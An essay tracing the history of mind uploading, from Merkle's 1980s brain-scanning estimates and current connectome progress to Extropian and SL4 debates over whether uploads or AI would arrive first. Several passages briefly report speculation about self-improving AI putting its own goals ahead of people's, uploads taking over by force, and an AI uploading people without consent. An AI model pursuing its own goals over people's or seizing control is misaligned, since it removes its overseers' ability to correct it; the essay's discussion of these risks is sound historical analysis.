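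*How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) bases its estimate on the work of Thomas Landauer, a researcher at Bell Communications Research. Landauer analysed experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures or listened to music and nonsense syllables, and took sensitive tests minutes or days later. Many of the experiments allowed for lucky guesses by also testing people who had never seen the material. Dividing what people retained by the time they had spent learning it gave about two bits a second for every kind of material. Over a lifetime that adds up to a little over 10^9 bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Landauer did not measure skills such as riding a bicycle.

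This figure doesn't make brains easier to scan, though it made them seem much more manageable. In the *Extropy* article, Merkle's estimates of the information needed to describe a brain ranged from Landauer's 10^9 bits to 10^28 bits for the position of every atom, and he considered 10^18 bits probably safe. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the nanotechnologist Eric Drexler discussed the gap in an email exchange (Kurzweil and Drexler, 2002). Kurzweil estimated that describing the brain's connections and their settings would take 10^16 bytes. Drexler agreed that rebuilding a person would take vastly more data than Landauer's figure. That figure doesn't show how to extract the compact version from the tissue, so a scanner has to record the much larger one.

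### Donaldson's question

In June 1989 Thomas Donaldson asked on a cryonics mailing list what significance Merkle's estimate of the brain's computing power had. He thought the number might be wrong by a factor of ten but called that trivia. He objected that a fast computer is not a brain. Someone would still have to write the software and discover how to connect the parts, and a machine that is fast at one problem may be slow at another.

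Merkle conceded most of this in his reply, *Re: Brain Computational Memory Limits* (1989). But he argued that researchers who could image a brain in molecular detail could work out what each small region does, duplicate it, and connect the duplicates as the brain connects the originals. The "grand pattern" might remain a mystery, but the computer would still have human abilities. Since its parts would switch at least a million times faster than synapses, it could work a million times faster than a person. He found this exciting but also worrying, because the people who decide what such machines do might not be people we like.

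The reply makes the argument depend less on computing power and more on scanning. The roundworm suggests that Donaldson was right to press the point. According to Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, one chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons, and the worm has only about 300. Its wiring diagram came out in 1986. So researchers had the hardware and the wiring diagram for a worm when the two men argued, but there is still no really good computer model of one. Schons attributes this to a shortage of data about how each neuron behaves.

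In *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), Sandberg and Bostrom developed Merkle's approach into a roadmap. It grew out of a 2007 workshop in Oxford and included suggestions from the 13 invited participants, one of whom was Merkle. Sandberg and Bostrom justified the effort partly by Hanson's argument that copyable brains would transform the economy. One of their main hypotheses, which Merkle had earlier put to Donaldson, was that people could emulate a brain without understanding it as a whole. They also set a stricter goal than simulation, which reproduces only what a system does. An emulation also reproduces the internal causes.

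Sandberg and Bostrom wanted anyone proposing an untested technology to list its untested assumptions and design experiments to check them. Merkle had done roughly half of this in his 1989 report, which ends with 20 numbered assumptions, most with a comment on how close existing equipment came to meeting them. He proposed no such experiments for the stains, the weakest part of his proposal, but he urged researchers to start at once on something small, such as a fruit fly.

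### The forecast and what happened

Merkle's first milestone was the fully automatic tracing of a cube of brain tissue 100 microns on a side in "perhaps a decade", so by about 1999. Computers had clearly reached that scale by 2019, when a Google team released an automated reconstruction of a whole fruit fly brain (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *A connectomics milestone*). The piece of fly brain that people then checked and published in 2020 is about 250 microns across (Popular Science, *Check out the most complete 3D brain map ever made*). Judged by scale alone, the milestone came about 20 years late. If the tracing must also be reliable without correction, computers have not fully met it, because people still need years to check and label a fly's neurons.

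The largest complete connectome, or map of neurons and their connections, covers the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly. It contains 166,000 neurons and 125 million connections, and Januszewski and Jain announced it in September 2026. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many neurons. For mammals, researchers have mapped only fragments. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex with about 120,000 neurons, and about the same volume of human cortex, in which people have fully checked 104 of some 16,000 neurons. A cubic millimetre is less than a millionth of a human brain, based on Merkle's figure for brain volume.

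Much of the shortfall comes from imaging. In 2023 the research charity Wellcome published *Scaling connectomics*, a plan for mapping a whole mouse brain. As Schons reports, it called for 20 electron microscopes running for about five years, at a cost of $200–300 million. A human brain has roughly 2,700 times the volume, so imaging it at the same speed would take 270,000 machine-years, compared with the 3,000 Merkle had allowed. Laboratories also cut thinner sections than Merkle planned, usually tens of nanometres thick. At 35 nanometres, a human brain would yield two million sections instead of 70,000.

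Merkle's more expensive mistake was about tracing neurons. Wellcome expected that having people correct the computer's errors in the mouse brain would cost another $7–21 billion, at least 20 times as much as the imaging. Merkle had written that software would eventually trace neurons because people can, but admitted that he could not infer from this whether "eventually" meant years or centuries. His budget nevertheless depended on his stated assumption that the software was "close" to the state of the art.

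Merkle's assumption that the price of computing would fall looks like his boldest, and it has held up well. The computation he described needs about 1.4 × 10^17 operations a second for three years. A current data-centre chip can perform more than 10^15 simple operations a second, so fewer than 150 chips could do it if 10,000 operations per voxel are enough. His estimate of the raw data has also held up well. He estimated 10^22 bits, or about 1.25 zettabytes, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect a human brain to need 2 to 2.8 zettabytes.

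Nobody offered Merkle the billion dollars, and funding is still modest. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and a $19 million effort to make connectome technology more widely available was newsworthy in October 2026 (The Transmitter, *Inside a $19 million effort to expand connectome technology*, 2026). More money might have brought better microscopes and software sooner. But a billion dollars in 2009 could not have bought a human connectome, so a lack of funding can't be the main reason the forecast failed.

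Costs have fallen sharply since Wellcome's plan. Schons now thinks a mouse connectome would take about five years and $100 million. One reason is expansion microscopy, in which a swelling polymer enlarges the tissue up to twenty times so that ordinary light can reveal the connections. Another is tracing software from Google that can proofread about 67,200 cubic microns an hour. At that rate, Merkle's cube would take 15 hours. The third is a set of protein labels that light up neurons in different colours. Merkle had suggested colour-coding neurons in 1989, but only for specially bred or infected animals. The neurons must make the proteins themselves, so a person hoping for an upload would have to be treated while still alive.

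*State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) uses a budget of $100 billion for a human brain and $1 billion for a mouse brain, and projects that costs will approach $1 per neuron by 2030. At that price, a human connectome would cost $86 billion. Merkle's $1 billion is worth about $2.6 billion today, so his estimate was too low by a factor of 30 to 40, even with technology decades newer than he expected to need.

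### What the wiring leaves out

A map of the brain would show which neurons connect, but a model also requires the strength of each synapse, how readily each neuron fires, and how chemicals circulating in the brain alter both. Merkle knew this, and said he would deal with function "all too briefly". He had some grounds for hope that a scan could reveal function too. In the cortex, synapses that excite the next cell look different from those that inhibit it. In sea snails, training changed a synapse's appearance in a way that matched its strength. Certain nerve poisons bind to just one kind of molecule, so a stain made from one could show where that molecule is.

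He conceded that many important molecules had no such stain and that he had not considered the problems of using several stains at once, issues he wrote "deserve a paper of their own". Some of the 100 bits he allotted to each synapse were therefore reserved for information that nobody could yet collect. Kurzweil later argued that a brain whose connections survived but whose synaptic settings were lost would be worse off than a newborn's, because it could not walk or speak and its wiring would be too specialised to learn again. Drexler thought that much of the machinery behind those settings was part of the synapse's structure, where a good enough scan might find it.

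Electron microscopes reveal little about which chemicals a synapse uses, and Zanichelli and colleagues describe working out function from structure as an open challenge. Recording the living brain would help, but no one has recorded more than 90 per cent of any animal's neurons at once, and the record for the worm is about half. Minsky expected that a copy could leave out most of the fine detail, but researchers still don't know which details those are.

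A fruit fly model published in 2024 gives the most encouraging evidence that wiring alone may be enough to simulate a brain. Schons describes how researchers at Berkeley built it from the exact connections of about 140,000 neurons and whether each neuron excites or inhibits others. When they fed in signals for the taste of sugar, the model produced the feeding response, and its activity matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. However, they had silenced most of the virtual brain, and the model could not fly, court or learn. In the same year, a team at Fudan University simulated the human brain's 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics chips, at 1/120 of real speed. They had to guess the connections from a brain scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

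Researchers expect to emulate a whole fruit fly or larval zebrafish in three to eight years, according to the Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. Schons expects emulation of a human brain to take a few decades, as Merkle did in 1989. Even if these forecasts are right, a preserved brain may not contain the information an upload would need in order to remember. The nonprofit Carboncopies helps run a competition with a grand prize of $100,000 for the first person to read a non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain, and nobody has won it.

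## The Extropians and SL4: whether uploads or AI would come first

*Extropy* magazine published Merkle's article on uploading in 1993 and Hanson's in 1994. According to Prisco's *A conversation with Max More*, More started the magazine in 1988 to organize ideas about life extension, space and intelligence. He founded it with Tom Bell, later a law professor, who used the pen name Tom Morrow. More also ran the Extropy Institute, which held conferences and gave its name to an email list.

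Max More summed up the Extropians' values as boundless expansion, self-transformation, dynamic optimism, intelligent technology and spontaneous order, which arises when people trade and cooperate freely without a central plan. His view of personal identity was close to Moravec's. His 1995 doctoral thesis, *The Diachronic Self*, argued that people survive through the continuity of their psychology and not of a particular body. This view is compatible with a person surviving as an upload.

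Perry Metzger started the email list in 1991 or 1992 and soon handed it over. It was private at first, partly so that members could speak without their employers finding out. When Eugen Leitl asked for a web archive in August 1996, More replied that there was "no archive for the first five years". Leitl had asked about a public archive, but More had private copies. Three weeks later, in *Extropians list archives (was transhuman sex)*, More (1996) offered them to anyone willing to ask the writers for permission to publish. In June 1999 Eliezer Yudkowsky, believing that nobody had kept the messages, compared the loss to the burning of the Library of Alexandria. More told him to relax, because he had "practically all of it".

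The public archive begins in July 1996, and about 130,000 messages are still online. Hanson thanked the list for many of the discussions behind his 1994 essay, but those took place while the list was private. The debates described below all took place later.

### Hanson's upload economy

Nine years of working on artificial intelligence had led Hanson to suspect that it was one of the hardest design problems people would ever face. He expected hardware to keep improving anyway, so computers as powerful as a brain might arrive well before anyone could write a program as intelligent as a person.

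Hanson thought uploading offered a way around the problem. Programmers can move software to a new machine without understanding it, as long as they understand the language it is written in. He thought researchers could move a mind in the same way if they could model the brain's small units. His argument did not depend on whether an upload would feel anything or be the same person. He expected that it would act as if it felt, that some people would volunteer, and that investors would pay for the procedure because uploads could do jobs. He thought many of the first uploads might be cryonics patients, if the law made it easier to experiment on their brains.

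Cheap copying would then transform the labour market. Hanson imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't mind whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to lend a copy of her the price of a new brain and body. She agrees if she expects the copy's life to be worth living after it has paid its bills and its debt. Suppose, using figures that are not Hanson's, that lawyers earn $100,000 a year and she would find life worthwhile on $20,000. She will keep agreeing to copies until competition pushes the wage down to $20,000. A few such lawyers are enough to cause this, as long as they don't conspire to keep wages up. Lawyers who insist on more lose their jobs, and much of the profession becomes copies of one woman. The same thing happens in other trades, because copies can also borrow money to retrain.

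Total wealth rises because there are many more workers. Ten thousand lawyers earning $20,000 each make twice as much in total as a thousand earning $100,000 each, and the people who own the computers, buildings and loans gain as well. People with only their wages would lose, but Hanson wrote that ordinary people with a share of this capital could stop working and still get richer.

The uploads' values would change too, even if nobody edited their minds. Investors would lend to capable people who were willing to work for low wages, so those people's copies would multiply. Hanson expected the survivors to value life even when it was hard and to give up any luxury that didn't make them more productive. They would regard the death of a copy much as people regard a party they were too drunk to remember. Some might have bodies 7 millimetres tall that moved about 260 times faster than ours and glowed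 from the heat.

This was an odd forecast for *Extropy*. *Extropianism*, a sympathiser's overview, presents the movement as a response to Thomas Malthus and later "doomsayers", who expected population to outgrow the food supply. Hanson predicted that population would again grow faster than wealth, though he thought natural selection would stop uploads from becoming as poor as possible.

He advised readers to prepare by owning shares and property and, if they could, by selling fractions of their future wages. He thought governments should permit uploading and, if voters insisted, tax the uploads to compensate the losers. He admitted that, counting each copy as a person, this would tax the poor to pay the relatively rich. A ban would only delay the work or move it to another country. He urged researchers to hurry because he thought delay would increase inequality. Computers would keep getting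 cheaper in the meantime, so the first uploads would run faster from the start and could fill most jobs before anyone else uploaded.

Hanson also considered whether uploads might refuse to repay their loans and take over by force. He compared them to short people, who could kill all the tall people tonight but don't, because some of their best friends are tall and because the killing might spread to other groups, such as blond people. He argued that violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he recommended letting uploads live, work and trade among everyone else, and warned against treating them as property.

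His own scenario makes this advice hard to follow. Billions of uploads might live in a single high-rise and think hundreds of times faster than the people outside. Many would be poor and in debt to those people. If most were copies of a few dozen originals, they could also act together much more easily than short people can.

### Arguments on the list

In September 1998 Hanson led a discussion of Vernor Vinge's "singularity", the point at which minds smarter than humans begin to set the pace of progress. He collected posts from it in *15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998). In one, Vinge wrote that uploading "sidesteps most people's impossibility arguments", but he also thought that just running an upload faster would give only "weak superhumanity", since the mind itself would be no greater. He thought the most likely outcome was a sudden takeoff from widely distributed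 computer systems, and the second most likely was no singularity.

In the discussion, Hanson challenged Yudkowsky's argument for explosive growth. In that argument, computers as intelligent as people take two years to double the speed of computers. Running on the new machines, they need one year for the next doubling, then six months, then three, so speed becomes infinite after four years. Hanson objected that the world's population had tripled since 1930 without computers improving three times as fast, and that doubling the number of chip researchers would hardly halve the time they needed. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the calculation as an illustration, and that it left out nanotechnology and improvements in the quality of thought. Hanson's objection also applies to uploads, because Yudkowsky expected speeded-up people to set off the same feedback.

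In a July 1999 thread, contributors returned to the question of whether a copy is the same person. One of them, den Otter, wrote that uploading by scanning was "utterly useless from the individual's point of view", because the copy would be someone else. Yudkowsky answered, "So. No backups." He also found den Otter inconsistent, because den Otter expected to change almost beyond recognition as he became superintelligent and accepted this as long as he stayed conscious and reasonably in control. Yudkowsky asked why it should matter which human such a mind had started from if two different starting points led to exactly the same result. Den Otter's position is consistent if survival depends on an unbroken process, but then it gives him no reason to expect anything he now values to survive.

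Their argument about technical routes centered on nanotechnology. Yudkowsky had been citing Merkle's report for the claim that one person could be uploaded by 2040. Den Otter checked the report and found no such date. In *Navigating nano, AI, and uploading (was IA vs AI)*, Yudkowsky (1999) conceded the point and added that Merkle was proposing only a wiring diagram, which Yudkowsky thought would give AI researchers a useful hint but would not preserve a mind. He then estimated how long each development would take after nanotechnology arrived: three months for military "goo" (self-copying machines used as weapons), a year for shields against accidental goo, and four years for uploading. If he was right, anyone waiting for nanotechnology to make uploading possible would first have to live through nearly four years in which these weapons existed.

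Another contributor, who signed as Robert, thought the order depended on which of two technologies came first, neither of which has arrived yet. Self-assembling molecular computers would supply enough computing power to upload people, but no easy way to turn the solar system into a superintelligence. A machine that could build diamond-like structures atom by atom would make that easy, so the superintelligence would come before uploads.

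### A list for the most shocking ideas

In *LIST*, Yudkowsky (1999) admired the Extropians for "throwing off sparkles of concentrated future shock" but relayed complaints that they rarely discussed what to do now. He wanted less speculation and more work, so he set up a restricted list for people trying to bring about the singularity as fast as possible. SL4 followed in the early 2000s. A participant recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that SL4 split off from the Extropians so people could talk coherently about the most shocking ideas.

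SL4 takes its name from a future-shock scale that ranks people by the technologies they can face with "calm acceptance", as Foresight Institute's *Yudkowsky's Scale of Future Shock Levels* puts it. Level three includes uploading, nanotechnology and human-level AI, while level four is the singularity and minds far beyond human ones. SL4's members were therefore supposed to take uploading for granted and argue about what came after it.

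Yudkowsky (2002), in *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, described SL4 as a "topic focus" list, not a "free speech" list, and said it preferred advanced topics to "rehashing the basics". The chat room, which SL4's page called "sometimes newbie-friendly", was more open to beginners. The separation from the Extropians seems to have been friendly, since the Extropy Institute lent its server for the first chat and many people used both groups' rooms.

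### Whether AI would come first

Before SL4 began, Yudkowsky was already arguing on the Extropians list that AI would come before uploading. In 1999 he argued that copying a person faithfully would require help from a mind smarter than a human, and that anyone who uploaded before then was a "suicide volunteer". In March 2000 he allowed one route from nanotechnology to uploading without AI. People would first adapt medical nanomachines to link their brains to computers, and these mildly enhanced people might then work out how to upload. By November 2001 he was calling uploading "post-Singularity technology" in *Intelligence enhancement*.

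In June 2002 Yudkowsky argued with Leitl, who wanted to stop research on self-improving AI. By Yudkowsky's account, Leitl had once suggested that a small group of uploads should avoid enhancing themselves, scan a few million people, spread the stored minds across the solar system and only then lift that restriction. Leitl had since called this only a sample. Yudkowsky asked how there could be enough computing power to upload millions of people while nobody had built an AI on the computers in basements. He also thought a ban would slow universities before companies, companies before armies, and democracies before rogue states.

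On SL4 in October 2004, Michael Wilson argued that abundant computing power would favour AI because programmers could use genetic algorithms to make up for what they didn't understand. These algorithms generate many variants of a program and keep those that work best. Wilson expected that, with enough computing power, "hopeful fools" in basements or university offices could eventually produce a dangerous AI this way.

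Yudkowsky and Wilson now seem to have been right that AI would come before uploads. As of late 2026, AI systems can prove famous mathematical conjectures and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, while nobody has emulated a whole fruit fly. Hanson had assumed that people must either design intelligence, which requires understanding it, or copy it from a brain. Developers instead trained large neural networks on human writing and other data, and they still understand only part of how the results work. Yudkowsky had not expected this either. In 1998 he thought he could build a superhuman AI himself within five years, given a Manhattan Project and as much computing power as a brain.

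This weakens Hanson's forecast more than a delay would. He expected investors to pay for uploads because human labour would still be valuable, and AI that does the same work more cheaply removes much of the reason to pay. Hanson and Yudkowsky debated again in 2008, and brain emulation was still among the topics. Their exchanges were later published as Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

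### Whether uploads would be safer

Den Otter wanted uploads first because he thought any superintelligence would be selfish and would treat people as a nuisance. He proposed that hundreds or thousands of people upload at the same moment, so nobody could get ahead. Michael Lorrey pointed out that somebody has to test the technology and that the first uploads will be expensive.

Yudkowsky answered that AIs had a 10 per cent chance of being benevolent on an extremely pessimistic estimate, while den Otter had a 1 per cent chance of being among the first six uploads on an extremely optimistic one. He concluded that working on AI was ten times better, even for someone who cared only about himself. Den Otter replied that the first group of uploads could as easily number 6,000, and asked who would step into a machine that killed its users nine times out of ten. He put the chance of survival under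 his own plan at over 10 per cent for everyone and up to 50 per cent for those taking part. Both men were guessing, and Yudkowsky said elsewhere in his message that one might as well flip a coin.

His deeper reason was that he distrusted human minds, which he considered messy and badly suited to changes in their architecture. He wrote that he would rather trust an AI than himself, and that he knew how to program altruism into one. He later lost that confidence, and in *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* he described realising that you could do everything you were supposed to do and "Nature was still allowed to kill you". A commenter on the essay quoted a December 2002 message in which he said he would welcome research on enhancing human intelligence if someone could find at least $100 million a year for it. If nobody knows how to make an AI benevolent, his 10 per cent was not pessimistic, and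 the case for starting from a human mind becomes much stronger.

Others objected to letting any one person decide. In November 1999 a correspondent, quoted in a reply by Charlie Stross, told Yudkowsky that by switching on his AI he alone would have "passed judgement on the world". Leitl said in 2002 that he trusted nobody "who goes on two legs" to build one. Yudkowsky answered that a "Friendly" AI, his term for a truly moral one, would learn how people reason about right and wrong instead of copying its programmers' conclusions, so the programmers would have no special say. He also expected it to respect people's wishes about uploading. He wrote that April that an AI that uploaded people without their consent, as an alternative to exterminating them, would be friendly but not "Friendly".

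The uploads-first position still has defenders. *A world of competing human emulations is a world I would actually want to live in* proposes emulating many people, so that if some turn out to be sociopaths, the rest can band together and enforce norms, as people do now. The essay also warns that a rival company could sacrifice everything human about its uploads to make them more intelligent, and suggests outlawing reckless modifications. Such a law would require the kind of enforcement that Yudkowsky doubted Leitl could get for a ban on AI.

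### Whether an upload could safely change itself

An upload that never changed would soon fall behind, so den Otter needed a safe way to make improvements. He suggested running slow copies of oneself, trying different settings on them, and then either ending each copy or merging with it. One could adopt the changes that worked and repeat the process, he thought. The method might catch a change that caused obvious madness, but it would be less useful against one that made the copy content to have lost something the original cared about. It is also hard to reconcile with his view that a copy is someone else, because the failed test subjects would then be other people.

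The problem came up on SL4 when Sebastian Hagen said that becoming an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. Wilson was appalled, and distinguished three kinds of change: moving a mind to new hardware, which need not affect its decisions; changing its goals so that it no longer wanted leisure; and replacing its way of reasoning so that it no longer had subjective experience. He thought experiences and their associations were so entangled in the brain that nobody could reliably contain the effects of altering either. He wrote that this was a reason to "be absolutely sure what you're doing before you start self-improving", not a reason to leave minds alone. He also feared that minds without experience would outcompete the rest and fill the universe with selfish replicators, much as Moravec had expected competition to strip uploads of everything human.

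Minsky had warned about self-improvement in a 1984 afterword to Vinge's *True Names*. He thought people would be tempted to build programs that made themselves more powerful, partly to avoid working out what they really wanted, and that a slight mistake in the design could lead such programs to put their own goals ahead of ours. An upload that rewrites itself is also a self-improving program. It has the advantage of starting with human goals, but Wilson worried that it could choose to give them up.

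### Politics and optimism

Critics thought the movement paid too little attention to politics. *Superlative Summary* (2007), a post on the blog Amor Mundi, lists the charge that nanotechnology enthusiasts neglected how politics would shape its effects on security and the economy. A reply in brackets agrees, but suggests that some of the complaint is about values, because the critics prize democracy for its own sake while many enthusiasts judge it by its results. Hanson did discuss politics, including taxes, bans and what would become of "one man, one vote" when voters could copy themselves. However, he mostly treated politicians as potential obstacles, and gave less thought to what workers might reasonably demand if their wages collapsed.

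Others saw these ideas as religion in disguise. In a post for The New Atlantis, Gubrud called the uploaded future the "Promised Land" of transhumanist prophets such as Moravec and Kurzweil. A contributor to *Comments on Vinge's Singularity* placed Vinge in a long tradition of hopes for transcendence and called its modern branch "techno-transcendentalism". The comparison may explain why people find these ideas attractive, but it doesn't show that any forecast is wrong.

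*Superlative Summary* also lists a more practical criticism, that many transhumanists gave too little weight to mainstream scientists' doubts that AI and life extension would arrive soon. More has moved some way towards the sceptics. In his conversation with Prisco, he doubted that large language models, the technology behind today's chatbots, would lead to superintelligence or soon solve ageing. He also expected regulation and culture to slow the spread of inventions. He now recommends cryonics as "Plan A", because the medical breakthroughs may come too late for his generation.
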